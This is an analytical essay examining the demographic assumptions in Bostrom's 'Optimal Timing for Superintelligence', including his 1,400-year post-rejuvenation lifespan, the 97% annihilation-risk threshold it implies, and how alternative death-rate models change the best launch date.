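Bostrom doesn't estimate how fast medicine will improve. He assumes that superintelligence would develop treatments that rejuvenate people of all ages, and that everyone would then have the yearly risk of death that healthy 20-year-olds have in rich countries. He puts this risk at 0.05% to 0.08% and uses 0.07%. If the yearly risk h never changes, the share of people still alive after t years is

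S(t) = exp(−ht)

and the average remaining life is 1/h. With h at 0.0007, that is about 1,400 years.

Few people would die close to that age. About 7% would die within their first 100 years, half would die within 990, and one in eight would live for more than 3,000. Deaths would be this spread out because a person who had lived for 1,000 years would be no more likely to die in the next year than a 20-year-old.

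This calculation relies on historical death rates as much as a Lee–Carter forecast does, but it uses their level at one age instead of their trend. Bostrom therefore doesn't have to extrapolate a rate of decline, and millions of people already have the risk he assumes. But each of them has it for only a few years. An average lifespan of 1,400 years requires the risk to stay that low for about 280 times as long as the five years from age 20 to 25.

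The result also depends a lot on whose death rate the calculation uses. The figures for pension plan members in the next table come from an appendix to the Society of Actuaries essays and are heavily rounded.

| Group | Yearly risk of death | Average years of life at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 10 | about 0.01% | about 10,000 |
| Women of 20 in American pension plans | about 0.02% | about 5,000 |
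| Bostrom's range, low end | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| Men of 20 in American pension plans | about 0.06% | about 1,700 |
| Bostrom's choice | 0.07% | 1,400 |
| Bostrom's range, high end | 0.08% | 1,250 |
| All Americans aged 30 | 0.13% | 770 |

Most of the difference in death rates between 10-year-olds and 20-year-olds comes from accidents and other external causes, not ageing. Either figure could therefore be right if treatments fully restored youth, depending on how carefully people lived. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader called the 1,400 years arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate a point.

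The bigger assumption is that rejuvenation would work at all. An 80-year-old American's yearly risk of death would have to fall from 4.6% to 0.07%, a cut of more than 98%. Bostrom gives no biological evidence that this is possible. He refers readers to earlier writings, including the essay in which Amodei predicts a life expectancy of 150.

### How 1,400 years becomes a 97% limit

Bostrom uses the figure to compare launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years. With it, there is a probability x that everyone dies at once, and otherwise people live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

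(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The next table repeats the calculation for other lifespans.

| Average years left after a successful launch | Risk of annihilation below which launching raises life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 50 | 20% |
| 60 | 33% |
| 100 | 60% |
| 590 | 93% |
| 1,400 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 99.6% |

Bostrom himself includes the 60-year case, as an example of what might happen if ageing remained untreated. Its 20-year gain is the smallest he considers, but it is as large as the gain in Shang's most extreme scenario. The 50-year case is roughly what a century of progress at the American pace would bring.

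The limit barely changes as life expectancy goes from 590 to 10,000 years, so it matters little whether 1,400 is the right number. The limit depends heavily on whether medicine can stop the risk of death from rising with age. If it can't, the limit drops to a third or less, even with a gain that most actuaries would consider enormous.

A forecaster who is unsure about this can average over the possibilities. Suppose a successful launch has a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and a 90% chance of leaving them with the same 40. The average is 176 years and the limit is 77%. With a 1% chance, the average is 54 years and the limit is 25%. So the argument still works for a forecaster who is quite sceptical about rejuvenation, though the result then depends mostly on a small chance of an extremely long life.

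The same arithmetic applies if the treatments work but only some people get them. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggested that they might go only to the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires. The average would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and almost any risk of annihilation would outweigh the gain. If a tenth of the population got the treatments, the limit would again be 77%, although nine people in ten would be risking their lives without getting treated.

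The 40 years are the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of the world's population, which is a little over 30. De Grey's two objections also apply to this subtraction, because it counts deaths that people have already escaped and leaves out future progress. Correcting it makes little difference to the limit, which would still be 96% if people had 50 years left.

Bostrom told another commenter that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable". The simple model shows only the conditions under which average lifespan goes up, and it gives the thousandth year of life the same value as the coming year. His later models give distant years less weight.

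### Dangers missing from the records of young adults

Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent infections, accidents and suicides. External causes account for most deaths at these ages. If they made up three-quarters of the 0.07% annual death rate and half of those deaths were prevented, the average would rise to about 2,300 years. He also mentions the possibility of copying minds into computers and keeping backups, which would allow much longer lives.

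On the other hand, the 1,400-year figure may be too high. It uses the death rates of young adults in rich countries in recent decades, which included a pandemic that mostly killed older people but no nuclear war or collapse of public order. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 60% chance of not happening in 50 years, so a calm half-century doesn't rule out such a risk. Over 1,400 years, the disaster would almost certainly happen at least once.

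Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a disaster that would kill a tenth of the population. This would raise everyone's yearly risk of death from 0.07% to 0.17% and cut the average lifespan from 1,400 years to about 590. If the disaster would kill everyone, the average would be about 93 years. An extra risk of 0.1% a year would shorten the life of a person with today's life expectancy by only a year or two, but people who no longer aged would lose most of their expected lifespan.

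One commenter guessed, without offering evidence, that nuclear war and similar disasters might have a combined chance of about 1% a year. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could reduce such dangers by helping to prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. That may be true, but the death rates of 20-year-olds are not evidence for or against it.

### Averaging over an unknown risk

Nobody knows what the yearly risk of death would be in a world without ageing, and this uncertainty changes the expected lifespan. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.02% or 0.12%. The average risk is still 0.07%, but the average lifespan is 5,000 years at the lower risk and 833 at the higher, so the expected lifespan is about 2,900 years.

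| | Risk known to be 0.07% | Even odds of 0.02% and 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of living another 100 years | 93% | 93% |
| Chance of living another 1,000 years | 50% | 56% |
| Chance of living another 5,000 years | 3% | 19% |
| Expected years of life | about 1,400 | about 2,900 |

The expected lifespan doubles because lowering a small risk adds far more years than raising it by the same amount takes away. The chance of living another century is almost unchanged, and the age that half of people reach rises only from 990 to about 1,250. Nearly all of the increase comes from people who live for several thousand years.

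Less likely possibilities can raise the expected lifespan even more. A 1% chance that the annual risk of death is only one in a million adds 10,000 years. Any nonzero chance that people could never die would make the expected lifespan infinite. Bostrom notes that expected lifespans may be infinite with or without superintelligence if more exotic possibilities are allowed, but he leaves those out of his paper.

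Expected lifespan is therefore a poor summary of a person's prospects in such a world. The chance of surviving for a given period is more informative, because it can't exceed 100% and unlikely scenarios barely affect it. A danger that exists in every scenario also limits the effect of uncertainty. With an extra risk of 0.1% a year, the expected lifespan is about 640 years if the rest of the risk is uncertain and 590 if it is known.

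### Constant risk before the launch

Bostrom also asks how long people should wait for safety research to make superintelligence less dangerous. To answer this, he needs to estimate how many people would die in the meantime, and he again assumes a constant yearly risk of death. He sets it at one in 40, or 2.5%, because that gives an average of 40 remaining years.

The average in Bostrom's model is reasonable, but the timing of the deaths is wrong. Most people's risk of death is low now and will rise steeply as they age, as the Gompertz law describes. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population, but his model has people dying at three times that rate in the first year.

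Suppose launching superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of annihilation, and safety research lowers that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting one year cuts the risk to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the loss is also two points. The gain and loss nearly cancel, and Bostrom finds that the best time to launch is about eight months away.

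At the actual death rate, the loss in the first year is only about 0.6 points. Even allowing for the gradual ageing of everyone now alive, the same reasoning gives a wait of roughly ten years, by which time the risk of annihilation would have fallen to about 7%. Replacing 1,400 years with 590 would change the wait much less, from eight months to about thirteen months. The example leaves out any preference for earlier years of life. Bostrom adds this preference in later versions but uses the same 2.5%.

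### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom considers that death rates might change before a launch. He thinks medicine is unlikely to lower them quickly, because new treatments must go through trials and then spread around the world. But his model lowers death rates to 0.07% a year as soon as superintelligence is launched. If testing and distributing the treatments took ten years, about 8% of the people now alive would die before getting them. The 97% limit would hardly change, since the survivors would still gain so many years of life.

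A treatment for ageing that arrived without superintelligence would matter more. Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now, so most people could reasonably wait until superintelligence was much safer. The expectation alone would change the best launch date, even before death rates fell.

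A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the paper models the pace of safety research in great detail but gives no probability that people could reach a 1,400-year life expectancy without superintelligence. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine had been slow and that AI might speed it up before superintelligence arrived, but he didn't give a number. Even a 10% chance of reaching 1,400 years by other means would raise the average number of years people have to lose from 40 to 176 and lower the limit on acceptable risk from 97% to 87%.
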